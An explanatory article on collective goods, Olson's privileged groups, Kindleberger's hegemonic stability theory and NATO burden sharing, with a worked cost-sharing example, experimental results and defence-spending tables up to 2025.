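# Privileged groups and hegemonic leadership in supplying collective goods

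## Collective goods and the idea of a leader who pays

A collective good, or public good, is one that its supplier cannot withhold from some members of a group once others have it. Clean air and national defence are the standard examples. Such goods tend to run short because each member does best when somebody else pays. In the 1960s the economist Mancur Olson pointed out an exception, in which one member may gain so much from the good that it is worth paying for all of it alone. He called a group with such a member privileged. In the 1970s another economist, Charles Kindleberger, argued that the world economy needs a country in roughly that position. Later writers developed his claim into what students of international relations call hegemonic stability theory.

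### Free riding and exclusion

Paul Samuelson set out the economists' definition of a collective good in 1954. Such a good is nonexcludable, so whoever supplies it to one person in the relevant area supplies it to everybody there, whether or not they pay. It is also nonrival, meaning that one person's use leaves as much for the others. An ordinary radio broadcast has both properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that nonrivalry alone is enough to upset a market. Competition pushes the price of a good towards the cost of serving one more customer. For a broadcast that cost is zero, and no business has a reason to transmit at a price of zero.

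A free rider is someone who benefits from a good without contributing to its cost. Drivers who enjoy cleaner air without paying to reduce their own exhaust are an everyday example. Suppose a hypothetical town has 1,000 drivers, and a cleaner exhaust costs $100 and improves the air by an amount worth 50 cents to each of them. Each cleaner exhaust produces $500 in total benefits, so if every driver buys one, each comes out $400 ahead. But a driver deciding alone gets back only 50 cents of the $100 he spends, so he is $99.50 better off not buying, whether or not the others buy. Every driver faces the same choice, so nobody buys one and the air stays dirty. The drivers have calculated correctly, because the town's interest in clean air doesn't give each driver an interest in paying for it.

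Large groups find it harder than small ones to supply a collective good. David Hume observed in 1739–40 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, since each knows that the project fails if he neglects his part. He thought a thousand people could hardly manage it, because each would look for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. Within a country, the usual remedy is compulsion. Voters can decide that everyone must pay for the army, and a citizen who votes for the tax need not worry that others will dodge it. Countries have no government above them with the power to tax, so this remedy is unavailable for goods shared between states.

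Some goods escape the problem because they are excludable, meaning that their suppliers can keep non-payers from using them. Whether a good is excludable can depend on how it is delivered. A television programme broadcast over the air is open to anyone with a set, while the same programme sent by cable reaches only subscribers, though it is still nonrival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls exclusion "merely a problem of technology, not of logic," but it is also a problem of expense, since some ways of keeping people out cost more than they bring in.

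Exclusion also determines what a supplier can do about free riders. People who pay for clean air cannot punish free riders by letting it get dirty again, because they have to breathe it too, whereas a cable company can disconnect a customer who doesn't pay. Much of the debate over leadership in the world economy is about which of these suppliers a leading country resembles. Open trade is like clean air when viewed as a general climate of low tariffs, but a country can also open its market to some partners and close it to others, which makes trade more like cable television. Gowa (2011) reports in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* that the first versions of hegemonic stability theory defined free trade as a public good, and that critics later challenged both that premise and the assumption that the world economy resembles a privileged group.

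### From Olson to Kindleberger

Before 1965 many students of politics assumed that people with a common interest would act on it. They predicted policy by counting the people on each side of an issue and weighting them by how strongly they felt. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, challenged this assumption by generalizing the reasoning about free riders. Ostrom, in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, quotes the central claim: unless the group is quite small, or something such as coercion makes its members contribute, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests." The claim soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". That name leaves out the exceptions, though they are what made Olson useful to people who study states, since few countries count for much in the world economy and one of them may be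 very large.

Kindleberger approached the question through history. In *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973), he asked why the slump that began in 1929 was so wide, so deep and so long, and blamed "British inability and United States unwillingness" to take responsibility for stabilizing the system. Britain had led the world economy during the gold standard era of the late nineteenth century. After the First World War it still wanted to lead but no longer could, and the United States, which had the means, was for political reasons not yet willing. *A Really Big Question*, a chapter on the early years of international political economy (the study of how politics and markets affect each other across borders), quotes the book's best-known line, that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer," and calls the book a landmark.

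The stabilizer buys other countries' goods and lends to them when nobody else will. Olson's theory is relevant because a stable world economy has the two features of a collective good. Countries that did nothing to produce the stability still benefit from it when they trade and borrow, and their doing so takes little away from anyone else. Kindleberger concluded that there would be too little stability unless a leader accepted "an undue share of the burdens". He expected other countries to free ride and thought a leader had to accept this.

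This is only suggestive evidence for a general rule. Kindleberger's account of the 1930s is detailed, but the wider pattern rests on the three periods that *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* compares: a stable gold standard under Britain, an unstable system without a leader between the wars, and a quarter-century of stability under the United States that ended in 1971. Three cases cannot separate the effect of a leader from everything else that differed between them, and the interwar years differed from the other two periods in many ways.

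### What Kindleberger had seen

Kindleberger's conviction owed at least as much to his jobs as to his reading. Mehrling, in *Money and Empire*, notes that he was a central banker from 1936 to 1942, at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, and then the Federal Reserve Board in Washington. During the war he chose bombing targets for the Office of Strategic Services, the American intelligence agency. Meardon (2014), in *On Kindleberger and Hegemony*, traces the idea of a single stabilizing country to his postwar work. Kindleberger ran the State Department's division of German and Austrian economic affairs from 1945 to 1947, then advised on the European Recovery Program, or Marshall Plan, under which the United States paid for much of Western Europe's reconstruction.

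In July 1973, the year of his book on the Depression, Kindleberger discussed this period with McKinzie (1977), an interviewer for the Truman Library, in *Charles P. Kindleberger Oral History Interview*. His recollections give a fair idea of how paying for collective goods looks from inside the leading country. American officials were desperate to get fuel to Europe and raised coal exports to forty million tons a year, loading barges as far away as Puget Sound, regardless of price. The European governments first asked for a programme of thirty billion dollars. The Americans told them to come back with less, and the figure fell to about sixteen billion over four years. Kindleberger agreed with the interviewer that the cut reflected what Congress would accept more than what Europe needed. He was in charge of the estimates that justified the money to Congress, and he was not proud of them.

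Kindleberger also recalled the earlier United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration (UNRRA), in which the United States, as he remembered it, paid roughly eighty per cent of the costs and had one vote in seventeen. William Clayton, the senior State Department official on economic matters, strongly disliked this arrangement. Under the Marshall Plan, therefore, no country received anything until it had signed its own agreement with the United States. Kindleberger thought this reasonable: "If you are paying for it you ought to have a veto." Otherwise, he said, other countries would be taxing the United States, and international politics had not reached that stage.

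The Marshall Plan fits a simple theory of collective goods less well than it may seem. Coal and wheat are private goods, since a ton burned in Lyon is not available in Turin, and the United States could refuse to ship it. The collective good, if there was one, was the recovery of Europe's economy, from which a country outside the programme might also benefit. The American government supported that recovery, which nobody could be made to pay for, by giving out goods it could withhold. It also used its power to withhold them to get terms it wanted, so the plan was partly a gift and partly a bargain.

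Kindleberger told McKinzie that the world he and his colleagues knew was collapsing, that only America was offering leadership, and that it was ridiculous to suppose the United States had acted to hold on to its export markets. He was an interested party recalling events a quarter of a century later, so his account is better evidence of how the officials saw themselves than of why Congress voted the money. He was more sceptical about the Marshall Plan's results than many of its admirers were. He said the terrible winter of 1947 had led people to exaggerate the war damage, and the good harvest of 1948 had then led them to exaggerate what the plan achieved.

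### A name its founder disliked

Kindleberger did not speak of hegemony in the 1973 book. According to *Influence and Hegemony* (2017), he never used the word to set out his view of leadership and "railed against the term". Mehrling described the attitude behind this in the Institute for New Economic Thinking interview *Meet the Man Who Helped Make the Dollar the World's Currency*, saying that Kindleberger had no interest in the dollar as a source of American power over others and thought of the dollar system as a public good.

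The political scientist Robert Keohane coined the name "hegemonic stability" in a 1980 paper, according to *A Really Big Question*. In *The Demand for International Regimes*, Keohane (1982) summarized the theory as the view that "concentration of power in one dominant state facilitates the development of strong regimes". A regime here is a set of rules and institutions that governs an area of international life, such as trade or money. Keohane did not hold this view, and he objected, among other things, that the theory could not explain why changes in regimes lag behind changes in the distribution of power.

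Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner, political scientists of the realist school, which treats states as rivals pursuing their own interests, had already taken up Kindleberger's idea in the mid-1970s, but without his assumption that the leader acts out of public spirit. Krasner examined a century and a half of trade history and found that markets were most open while a dominant state was rising. He assumed that such a state opens markets because openness serves its interests. On this view, a leader may threaten to cut off trade or investment to make others share the costs, and it may arrange the system to benefit itself at their expense.

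Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, sorted out the resulting confusion by distinguishing a "benevolent" strand of the theory from a "coercive" one. *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* summarizes the benevolent leader as a state with preponderant resources that provides public goods to all the others. A coercive leader makes the others pay for them. Snidal adds that both strands assume the goods are public, so the question of whether states can be excluded from them applies to the whole theory, not only to the benevolent strand. Kindleberger never accepted what had become of his argument. In the 1990s, when he was in his eighties, he returned to the German currency reform of 1948 in an essay written with F. Taylor Ostrander, an old friend who had also worked on the reform. Meardon reads the essay as an effort to reclaim the theory from the scholars who had developed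 it.

### What makes a member large

A hegemon is a state much stronger economically than any other, able to change outcomes for all of them by its own actions. The word comes from a Greek verb meaning "to lead", though it sounds harsher today. Keohane described the United States after 1945 as Gulliver among the Lilliputians, and few people would dispute that description of the country at that time. Its position in later decades is harder to judge. Much of the writing of the 1970s and 1980s took for granted that American hegemony was ending, but *A Really Big Question* concludes that the distribution of power had shifted much less than these writers assumed.

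"Large" can mean different things. In Olson's argument, a large member is one that receives a large share of the benefit, which makes paying alone worthwhile. Kindleberger's stabilizer needs wealth because it has to lend and buy when others cannot. For Gilpin and Krasner, the power to compel matters most. A country may have all three, as the United States nearly did in 1947, but having one does not guarantee the others. A small island that lives by shipping may gain more than anyone from safe sea lanes but be unable to afford a patrol boat. On Kindleberger's account, Britain in the 1930s had reason to want a stable system but lacked the money, and the United States, which had it, stayed out. Under UNRRA, the United States paid most of the costs but could still be outvoted. The Marshall Plan then gave it a way to turn its wealth into control.

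The dispute between the benevolent and coercive versions therefore involves three separate questions: whether the largest member will pay for the good, what it will take in return (money, votes or obedience), and whether the others can supply the good without it. They might manage this if a few of them would together gain enough to pay even if everyone else rode free, but those few would then face a free-rider problem among themselves.

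The same questions now come up about artificial intelligence, because a few frontier developers (firms whose AI models are among the most capable yet) and the states that host them could supply safety research, tests and standards that protect everyone, including their rivals. A firm or state far enough ahead might find it worthwhile to fund this work alone, or it might use its lead to set terms for the others.

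## When one member gains enough to pay for everyone

The largest member of a group will pay for a collective good alone if its share of the gain exceeds the whole cost. Olson worked out when this happens, using the example of property owners who lobby for a tax rebate. If the lobbying succeeds, every owner gets the rebate, including those who did not lobby. The group's total gain depends on the rebate rate and the total value of its property. An owner with a tenth of the property gets a tenth of the gain, and this fraction is his benefit share, F.

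### Olson's condition

Let T be the amount of the good, V the group's total gain from it, and C its total cost. A member that buys the good alone receives F × V and pays C. Another unit is worth buying as long as it adds more to the member's own gain than to the cost, so the member stops at the amount where

F × dV/dT = dC/dT.

Here dV/dT is the group's marginal gain (what one more unit adds to the members' combined gain) and dC/dT is the marginal cost (what one more unit adds to the total cost). A member who gets half the group's gain stops buying more when another unit would bring the group only twice what it costs.

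This equation gives the best amount to buy, but even the best amount may lose money. The member therefore has to compare totals as well. Buying pays only if F × V is greater than C, which is the same as

F > C/V

at the amount the member has chosen. Olson gave this inequality more weight than the equation, because it decides whether the group gets any of the good at all.

The two conditions can give different answers because collective goods tend to be expensive to start. A group may have to set up an organization before it can get anything, and many goods, such as bridges, can't be supplied in small amounts. Olson therefore expected the average cost per unit to fall at first. Later it rises, because a group that keeps asking for more meets more resistance.

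Olson showed that the same rule covers firms in a market, where the collective good is a high price. A firm that cuts its output raises the price for all its rivals too. Suppose production costs nothing and the price rises by 4 per cent whenever the industry's output falls by 1 per cent. A firm then has reason to stop expanding only if it has at least a quarter of the industry's sales. In an industry of a thousand equal firms, the price would have to rise by 1,000 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in output before any of them held back. The nineteenth-century economist Augustin Cournot had already reached this result for markets, and Olson regarded it as a special case of his own.

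### A worked example

A hypothetical group of five members gains a total of 100 from each unit of a good. Supplying T units costs 100 + 5T², so there is a fixed cost of 100, and each unit adds more to the cost than the one before. One member has a benefit share of 0.6 and the other four have 0.1 each.

The largest member gains 60 from each unit. Marginal cost is 10T, which reaches 60 at six units, so the member buys six. The six units cost 280 and bring it 360, for a net gain of 80. The purchase also meets Olson's inequality, since 280 divided by the group's gain of 600 is 0.47, less than the member's share of 0.6. The other four members pay nothing and gain 60 each. None of them wants to add a seventh unit, which would cost 65 and bring the buyer 10.

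Six units are too few for the group. A seventh would be worth 100 to the five members together, but the largest member would get only 60 of that and won't pay the 65 it costs. The group does best at ten units, where the marginal cost reaches 100. Its gain after costs would be 400, compared with 320 at six units. The group falls short because the largest member ignores the 40 that each unit brings to the others.

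Olson's remedy is to divide the cost of each extra unit in the same proportions as the benefit. If the largest member pays 60 per cent and each of the others pays 10 per cent, all five want exactly ten units. But the small members have a good reason to refuse. Ten units cost 600, so a small member would pay 60 for a gain of 100 and keep 40. It keeps 60 if it lets the largest member buy six units alone. The four small members are therefore better off with the shortfall, although the group as a whole loses from it.

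If the five members instead have equal shares of 0.2, the best purchase any of them could make alone is two units, which would cost 120 and give the buyer a benefit of 40. Nobody buys, although ten units would leave the group 400 ahead.

In this example, a member with share F of the benefit wants 10F units and has a net gain of 500F² − 100. The threshold between these two groups is F = 0.447, where the net gain is zero. The table shows what happens as the largest share gets smaller, if every other member's share is too small for them to buy any units.

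| Largest benefit share | Units supplied | Largest member's gain after costs | Whole group's gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8 | 220 | 380 |
| 0.60 | 6 | 80 | 320 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 25 | 275 |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 1.25 | 248.75 |
| 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Supply shrinks steadily to about four and a half units and then drops to zero. The start-up cost of 100 causes this sudden drop. Without it, the largest member would always gain from buying a little, and supply would shrink gradually. A leading country whose share of the benefit is slowly declining might therefore keep paying for a long time and then refuse altogether. This is more likely with a new undertaking than with an existing one, because a member that has already spent the 100 needs to consider only the cost of continuing.

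The figure of 0.447 applies only to a group that gains 100 from each unit. Suppose a hundred newcomers join, each gaining 10 per unit, and serving them costs nothing extra. The largest member's share falls from 0.6 to about 0.05, but that member still gains 60 from every unit, so it still buys six. The group's optimum, however, rises from 10 units to 110. Olson acknowledged in a note that he could have based the argument on the individual member's costs and benefits alone. He used shares to study the effect of group size. But a falling share gives a member reason to stop paying only when its own gain falls too.

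### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson sorted groups by whether any member has a reason to act. In a privileged group, one member is willing to pay the full cost of the good, so the group needs no organization or agreement to get it. Its members may still agree to spread the cost or to get more of the good.

In an intermediate group, no member gains enough to pay for the good alone, but the group is small enough for members to notice who contributes. The five equal members in the example form such a group. If they agreed to share the cost and one stopped paying, the others' bills would rise, and they might give up the project. A member that foresaw this might keep paying, or it might gamble that the others would accept the loss. Olson thought that theory could not settle which would happen, and claimed only that an intermediate group never gets the good without some coordination.

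A latent group is so large that no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to anyone else. Nobody reacts when a member fails to contribute, so no member has a reason to contribute. Such a group gets the good only through what Olson called selective incentives, rewards for those who contribute or punishments for those who don't. He called the group "latent" because it has a power to act that these incentives can bring out.

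The boundaries between types of group depend on more than the number of members. Publishing a list of who has paid can make contributions noticeable in a group where they otherwise wouldn't be. A very large group can also be privileged, if the good is cheap enough for one member to buy it for millions of people. Olson chose not to exclude this case by defining every such group as small, because his claim about large groups would then have been true by definition and impossible to test. Instead he assumed, as an empirical matter, that the goods large groups want usually cost more than any one member would gain.

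A privileged group does not always get its good. Olson wrote only of a "presumption" that it will. If several members would each gain from paying alone, each may hold back in the hope that another will pay. Olson thought it unlikely that they would all keep making this mistake forever, but a delay can be damaging when the good is a loan in a financial panic.

### Whether larger groups do worse

Olson concluded that the larger a group is, the less it will further its common interests, because each member's share of the benefit is smaller, a few members are less likely to gain enough to act for the rest, and organizing many people is harder than organizing a few. He offered modest evidence, citing a study by the sociologist John James, who found that in a large bank the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members, while the others averaged 14. But people who want a quick decision often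 appoint a small committee, so the difference may reflect how managers design committees more than how size affects a group's behaviour.

The claim also confuses falling further short of the best amount with getting less of the good. In the worked example, a hundred newcomers left the group much further from its optimum, but it still got six units. A larger group can fall further short and still get as much, or even more. In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), Esteban and Ray study when this happens, using a model in which several groups compete for a prize and their members choose how much effort to put in.

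Whether a larger group is more likely to win than a smaller one depends on how quickly effort becomes harder to give. Olson in effect treated each further hour or dollar as an equal burden on a member, while Esteban and Ray let the burden of each further unit rise. If a member's total burden grows with the square of the hours he works, ten people who give ten hours each bear a burden of 100 apiece, while a hundred people who give one hour each supply the same total at a burden of 1 apiece. Esteban and Ray found that when the burden grows at least this steeply, the larger group is more likely to win even if its members have to divide the prize among themselves. When the burden grows more slowly, the larger group is still more likely to win if enough of the prize is a collective good, which each member can enjoy in full however many others do.

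They suggested that the result could explain why people lobbying for welfare payments form broad movements, while firms lobbying for tariffs form narrow ones. Poor people contribute mainly time, and each person has only so many hours in a day. Rich groups contribute money, and they can often raise more of it without each extra dollar being much harder to raise.

Esteban and Ray's model assumes that a small first effort is almost no burden. In practice, everyone may have to give up an evening or buy a train ticket before taking part achieves anything. A very large group then loses some of its advantage, because tiny contributions are no longer worth making. Esteban and Ray also deliberately excluded members who would be willing to pay for everything themselves. Their argument therefore leaves Olson's account of privileged groups intact but weakens his pessimism about all other groups, which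 is relevant to whether the rest of the world could supply collective goods without a leader.

### What changes when members are rich or poor

In the worked example, the largest member buys everything and the others buy nothing. Olson warned in a note that this was "much too simple". A member that has spent much of its income on the good feels poorer and becomes more reluctant to spend the rest. The free riders are better off because they received the good for nothing, and they may now want more of it than the largest member supplies. These income effects tend to keep the largest member from paying the whole cost.

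When several members contribute, one of them may grow richer at the others' expense without changing the total supply of the good. The economist Peter Warr found this in 1983, and *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) extended his finding, now known as the neutrality result. It holds for small redistributions of wealth among members who already contribute.

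A hypothetical case with two countries shows why. Each has an income of 60 and wants the total supply of the good to equal half the sum of its own income and the other's contribution. Each gives 20, so the total is 40 and each has 40 left to spend on itself. If 10 of income then moves from one to the other, the richer country, with 70, gives 30, and the poorer, with 50, gives 10. The total is still 40 and each still has 40 left for itself, so the transfer has made neither better nor worse off.

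Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, give a short proof that this result does not depend on the particular numbers. The total amount of the good that a contributor wants depends on its own income plus what the others give. The total supplied must equal the amount each contributor wants, which gives one equation per contributor. When these equations are added, incomes appear only as a sum, so the total supply depends on the contributors' combined income, not on how it is divided among them.

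The result holds only while the same members keep contributing. If the transfer in the example is 30, the richer country has 90 and gives 45. The poorer country has 30 and gives nothing, and because it cannot cut its contribution any further, the total rises to 45. Concentrating wealth in one contributor therefore has no effect on the supply until the other stops contributing (here at a transfer of 20), and increases it after that.

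Greater inequality can benefit even the members who become poorer. Faias and colleagues describe a case, due to Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler, in which only one of three people contributes to the good and each of the other two gives him a dollar. He spends part of the two dollars on the good. If the extra supply is worth more than a dollar to each of the other two, all three are better off, and this is easier to achieve when there are more non-contributors. The non-contributors have to act together, though, because none of them would give the dollar alone.

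The neutrality result does not apply directly to a dominant economy. In the model, a dollar buys the same amount of the good whoever spends it, no start-up cost prevents small contributions, and contributors take the prices of ordinary goods as given. According to *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, neutrality fails when contributors take account of how their own contributions change those prices, even if all the countries are identical. A country that leads the world economy is large enough to move world prices. The result is still a reason not to infer a country's willingness to pay directly from its share of world income.

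### Privileged groups in the laboratory

Olson's reasoning implies that any person or country that gains from paying alone will pay, and the rest will not. Reuben and Riedl (2009), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, tested this prediction with 81 people at the University of Amsterdam, who played in groups of three that stayed together for ten rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool.

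In normal groups, each token in the pool paid every player half a token. A player who contributed one therefore lost half a token, although the group gained half a token. In privileged groups, one player chosen at random received one and a half tokens for every token in the pool, while the other two still received half. This high-benefit player profited from every token he contributed, whatever the others did. If all players were purely selfish, a privileged group should therefore contribute 20 of its 60 tokens, all from the high-benefit player, and a normal group should contribute none.

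Privileged groups contributed an average of 26.0 tokens per round, compared with 12.6 in normal groups. By the last round, the privileged groups' average was 20.4, almost exactly the amount predicted if players were selfish. Their low-benefit players gave about as little as players in normal groups, 4.5 tokens each compared with 4.2.

The high-benefit players gave only 17 tokens on average, even though every token they kept made them poorer. Reuben and Riedl found that these players gave less after rounds in which the other two had given little, and concluded that they were holding back to discipline the other two.

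Olson doubted that a large member could make such a threat believable, because he thought a cutback would hurt it more than the small members. His argument leaves out the money the large member saves by cutting back. In the worked example, when the largest member cuts from six units to five, it gives up 60 in benefit but saves 55 in cost, so it loses only 5, while each small member loses 10. The largest member loses more than a small member only if the cut is deep. In the laboratory, when the high-benefit player withheld a token, that player and each of the others lost half a token. The loss was small enough for the player to try the tactic, but it didn't work, and the low-benefit players' contributions continued to fall.

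Other groups in the experiment could punish free riders. After seeing who had contributed what, a player could spend one token to take three from someone else. With punishment, normal groups rose from 12.6 tokens to 47.2, while privileged groups rose only from 26.0 to 37.1 and lost their lead. All three players contributed everything in 35.5 per cent of rounds in normal groups and in 6.7 per cent of rounds in privileged ones.

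Reuben and Riedl attributed the difference to both high-benefit and low-benefit players. High-benefit players punished somewhat erratically, paying little attention to how much each of the others had given. Low-benefit players responded weakly to punishment. After being punished, a player who had given nothing raised his contribution only about half as much in a privileged group as in a normal one. In the early rounds, low-benefit players also tended to punish the high-benefit player simply for being in that position. Low-benefit players earned 24.2 tokens per round when punishment was available and 28.5 when it was not.

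Reuben and Riedl think the players probably disagreed about what was fair. In a normal group, a large contribution is plainly generous. The high-benefit player's contribution may look generous too, but he profits from it, so the others may feel that they owe him nothing. The experiment did not measure these feelings directly. If this explanation is right, a leading country that profits from the good it supplies can expect little gratitude for paying, and resentment if it penalizes countries that don't pay.

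The 27 groups were divided among four versions of the game, so the exact averages are less reliable than the large differences. For instance, the gap between 47.2 and 37.1 is not statistically significant, while the much smaller effect of punishment on low-benefit players in privileged groups is. The game also had no start-up cost, so it tested whether a member that gains from paying will pay, not whether supply collapses at a threshold.

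### Interest without power

Reuben and Riedl's high-benefit players had a greater interest in the good than anyone else in their groups, but they were no stronger, since they had the same 20 tokens and paid the same price to punish. Likewise, F in Olson's condition measures only a member's interest in the good, not the member's wealth or strength.

A member can also have reason to contribute because it produces the good more efficiently than others, even if it benefits no more than they do. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, modelled a group whose members share the benefit equally but differ in how much of the good they produce per unit contributed. Players decide whether to contribute by comparing what they earned with what the other choice would have earned them, and sometimes choose at random. If random choices favour neither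 option, a player contributes more than half the time exactly when each unit it gives produces more units of the good than the group has members. In a group of three whose members produced one, three and nine units of the good per unit given, they contributed about 27, 50 and 90 per cent of the time respectively.

Neither a large benefit nor a low cost guarantees that a member can pay. The largest member in the worked example must pay 280 before it receives 360. If its share rises from 0.6 to 0.8, it will buy eight units instead of six, but it will be no better able to make others pay for them.

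## Who bears the cost once the largest member pays

In the worked example, the largest member got 60 per cent of the benefit but paid the whole cost. The small members had no reason to contribute, because they already had more of the good than they would have bought for themselves. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

Olson regretted the moral overtones of the word "exploitation" and warned that no moral conclusion could follow from a purely logical argument. He kept the word because people commonly use it when sacrifices and benefits are out of proportion, and he thought it would be pedantic to choose another. The small members take nothing from the largest one, which still gains 80 in the example.

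Olson doubted that the others would believe a threat by the largest member to buy less. He also thought that the largest member had little to gain by bargaining. It can get only a small contribution from a small member, which may not be worth the trouble and risk of bargaining, whereas a small member that bargains well can get a large contribution from the largest.

### Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis

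Olson and the economist Richard Zeckhauser applied this reasoning to the NATO military alliance. Its European members spent a smaller part of their incomes on defence than the Americans did, although they were nearer the front line and less able to defend themselves alone. Some observers attributed this to American moral superiority. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, looked for an explanation in each country's own interest.

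In their model, each government sets its defence budget based on what its allies spend. Protection that the allies pay for works like extra income. The government takes part of this gain as greater security and spends the rest on other things, so its own defence budget falls as its allies' budgets rise. The alliance reaches equilibrium when no government wants to change its budget, given what the others spend.

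Olson and Zeckhauser imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, with the same tastes and income per head, but Big Atlantis has twice the population. Suppose it also spends twice as much on defence, which seems fair. One more unit of defence protects both countries and costs the same whichever buys it, but it is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis, which has twice as many people to protect. So if Little Atlantis is content with the present amount, Big Atlantis wants more, and if Big Atlantis is content, Little Atlantis wants to cut back. Either way, Big Atlantis ends up paying more than twice as much as Little Atlantis.

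The earlier two-country example shows how large the effect can be. Each country wants total defence spending to equal half the sum of its own income and the other's contribution. Without an ally, a country with an income of 72 would spend 36 on defence, and one with an income of 48 would spend 24. As allies, they settle at 32 and 8. The larger country has one and a half times the smaller one's income but spends four times as much on defence. Both gain from the alliance, because each now has 40 units of defence and pays less than before, but the smaller country has cut its defence budget by two thirds and the larger one by only a ninth.

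The model has an exception in an all-out war, or when people feel extremely insecure. A government may then put everything it gains from its allies into still more defence, so its own budget doesn't fall. Olson and Zeckhauser gave the example of Britain, which kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States added more and more forces to the same side.

### What the figures showed in the 1960s

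If the model is right, larger allies should on average spend larger percentages of their incomes on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser ranked fourteen NATO members by national income in 1964 and by the percentage of it they spent on defence. The United States came first in both rankings, spending 9.0 per cent, and Luxembourg came last in both, spending 1.7 per cent. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.49. This correlation was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and differences in income per head did not account for it.

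Two of the fourteen countries strongly affect the result. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 per cent, the second-highest share. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, a war unrelated to NATO's purposes. The correlation rises to 0.73 without Portugal and falls to 0.36 without the United States, which is too low to be significant in so small a sample. The figures therefore give more support to the claim that one very large member pays a disproportionate share than to a general rule about size.

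A comparison of two kinds of spending within NATO is more persuasive. Members paid for their own forces but shared the cost of pipelines, supply depots and other common infrastructure in negotiated percentages. A country that must pay a fixed percentage of every addition cannot leave the next one to others. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore predicted that infrastructure costs would not burden the large members in the same way as military spending. In 1960 the United States had 63 per cent of the members' combined income and accounted for 74 per cent of their military spending, but paid only 37 per cent of the infrastructure costs. Countries with larger national incomes tended to pay a smaller percentage of that income for infrastructure (the correlation was −0.54).

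National character does not easily explain why the same governments were generous in one account and sparing in the other. But the accounts differed in more than cost sharing, because the depots and pipelines stood in continental Europe, earned foreign currency for the countries there and eventually became their property.

Olson and Zeckhauser extended the test to other organizations. The United Nations assigns each member a quota, so they predicted that larger countries would pay their quotas more fully. Among 97 members in 1961 the correlation was 0.40, significant at the 1 per cent level. Foreign aid benefits all the donors if they all want poor countries to develop. For aid, one set of figures gave a correlation of 0.77 and another gave 0.44, which was not significant, and they left the question open. Many donors were mainly helping their own past or present colonies, so they had a reason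 to give regardless of what other donors did.

Olson and Zeckhauser declined to conclude that small allies ought to pay more. A doctoral thesis they cited had judged NATO's cost shares by the standard of Britain's progressive taxes and found that the United States paid about the right amount, the larger European members too much and the smaller ones too little, but a different standard would give a different result. They also thought American appeals for "fair" shares would be divisive and ineffective, because low spending served the small members' interests. They recommended that members share the cost of each addition to the alliance's forces, as they already did for infrastructure.

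NATO still shares some costs in this way. The United States pays about 14.9 per cent of the alliance's common funds, although it has 52 per cent of the members' combined income, according to *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), a briefing from the Washington research institute CSIS.

### When defence also buys national benefits

The correlation between size and defence spending weakened from the late 1960s. The economist Todd Sandler and his co-authors explained the change with a joint-product model, in which one purchase yields several benefits, only some of them collective. *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler 1993) surveys this model alongside Olson and Zeckhauser's simpler one. A missile that deters an attack on any ally is close to a pure collective good. An army brigade guarding its own country's border can't defend another at the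 same time, but its soldiers can also help at home after floods or put down a rebellion. As NATO came to rely less on the threat of immediate nuclear retaliation and more on conventional forces, a larger share of each country's spending went to its own protection.

A member now buys another unit if its share of the collective benefit plus the whole of its national benefit exceeds the cost. In the worked example, a seventh unit cost 65 and brought a small member only 10. With a national benefit of 60 as well, that member would receive 70 and buy the unit. The more important national benefits are, the less a country's spending depends on its size.

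Olson and Zeckhauser had already seen this possibility. They argued that allies that distrust one another keep larger forces, so a quarrelsome alliance may be better armed than a harmonious one. They advised the United States not to hope for too much unity, because "it might prove extremely expensive." In *collective action* (2008), a dictionary entry, Olson later accepted that such private benefits make the exploitation less extreme, but maintained that it tends to persist.

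The size of a NATO member's economy is now almost unrelated to the percentage of it that the member spends on defence, unlike in the 1964 figures. Olson and Zeckhauser's test, applied to the spending estimates in NATO's annual report, gives a correlation of 0.29 for 2014, which is not significant, and almost exactly zero for 2025. Leaving out the six European members that border Russia raises the 2025 correlation only to 0.20.

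The United States still spends more on defence than its share of NATO members' income would imply. In 1964 it had 60 per cent of the fourteen members' income and accounted for 71 per cent of their defence spending. In 2025 its shares were 52 per cent and about 60 per cent. But its forces also serve American interests in Asia and elsewhere, so its total defence budget overstates its contribution to NATO.

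### NATO's spending since 2014

In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, NATO's leaders agreed to aim to spend 2 per cent of national income on defence. At The Hague in June 2025 they replaced this with a target of 5 per cent by 2035, made up of 3.5 per cent for core defence and up to 1.5 per cent for related purposes such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks. Spain obtained an exemption. The table gives NATO's figures for core defence spending in 2014, 2021 (the last full year before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine), 2024 (the last year before Donald Trump returned to the presidency) and 2025.

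| Defence spending, % of GDP | 2014 | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.71 | 3.47 | 3.30 | 3.19 |
| Poland | 1.86 | 2.19 | 3.76 | 4.30 |
| Latvia | 0.97 | 2.16 | 3.30 | 3.74 |
| Lithuania | 0.88 | 1.95 | 3.07 | 4.00 |
| Germany | 1.16 | 1.43 | 2.00 | 2.39 |
| France | 1.82 | 1.90 | 2.04 | 2.05 |
| Canada | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.43 | 2.00 |
| Spain | 0.92 | 1.02 | 1.42 | 2.00 |
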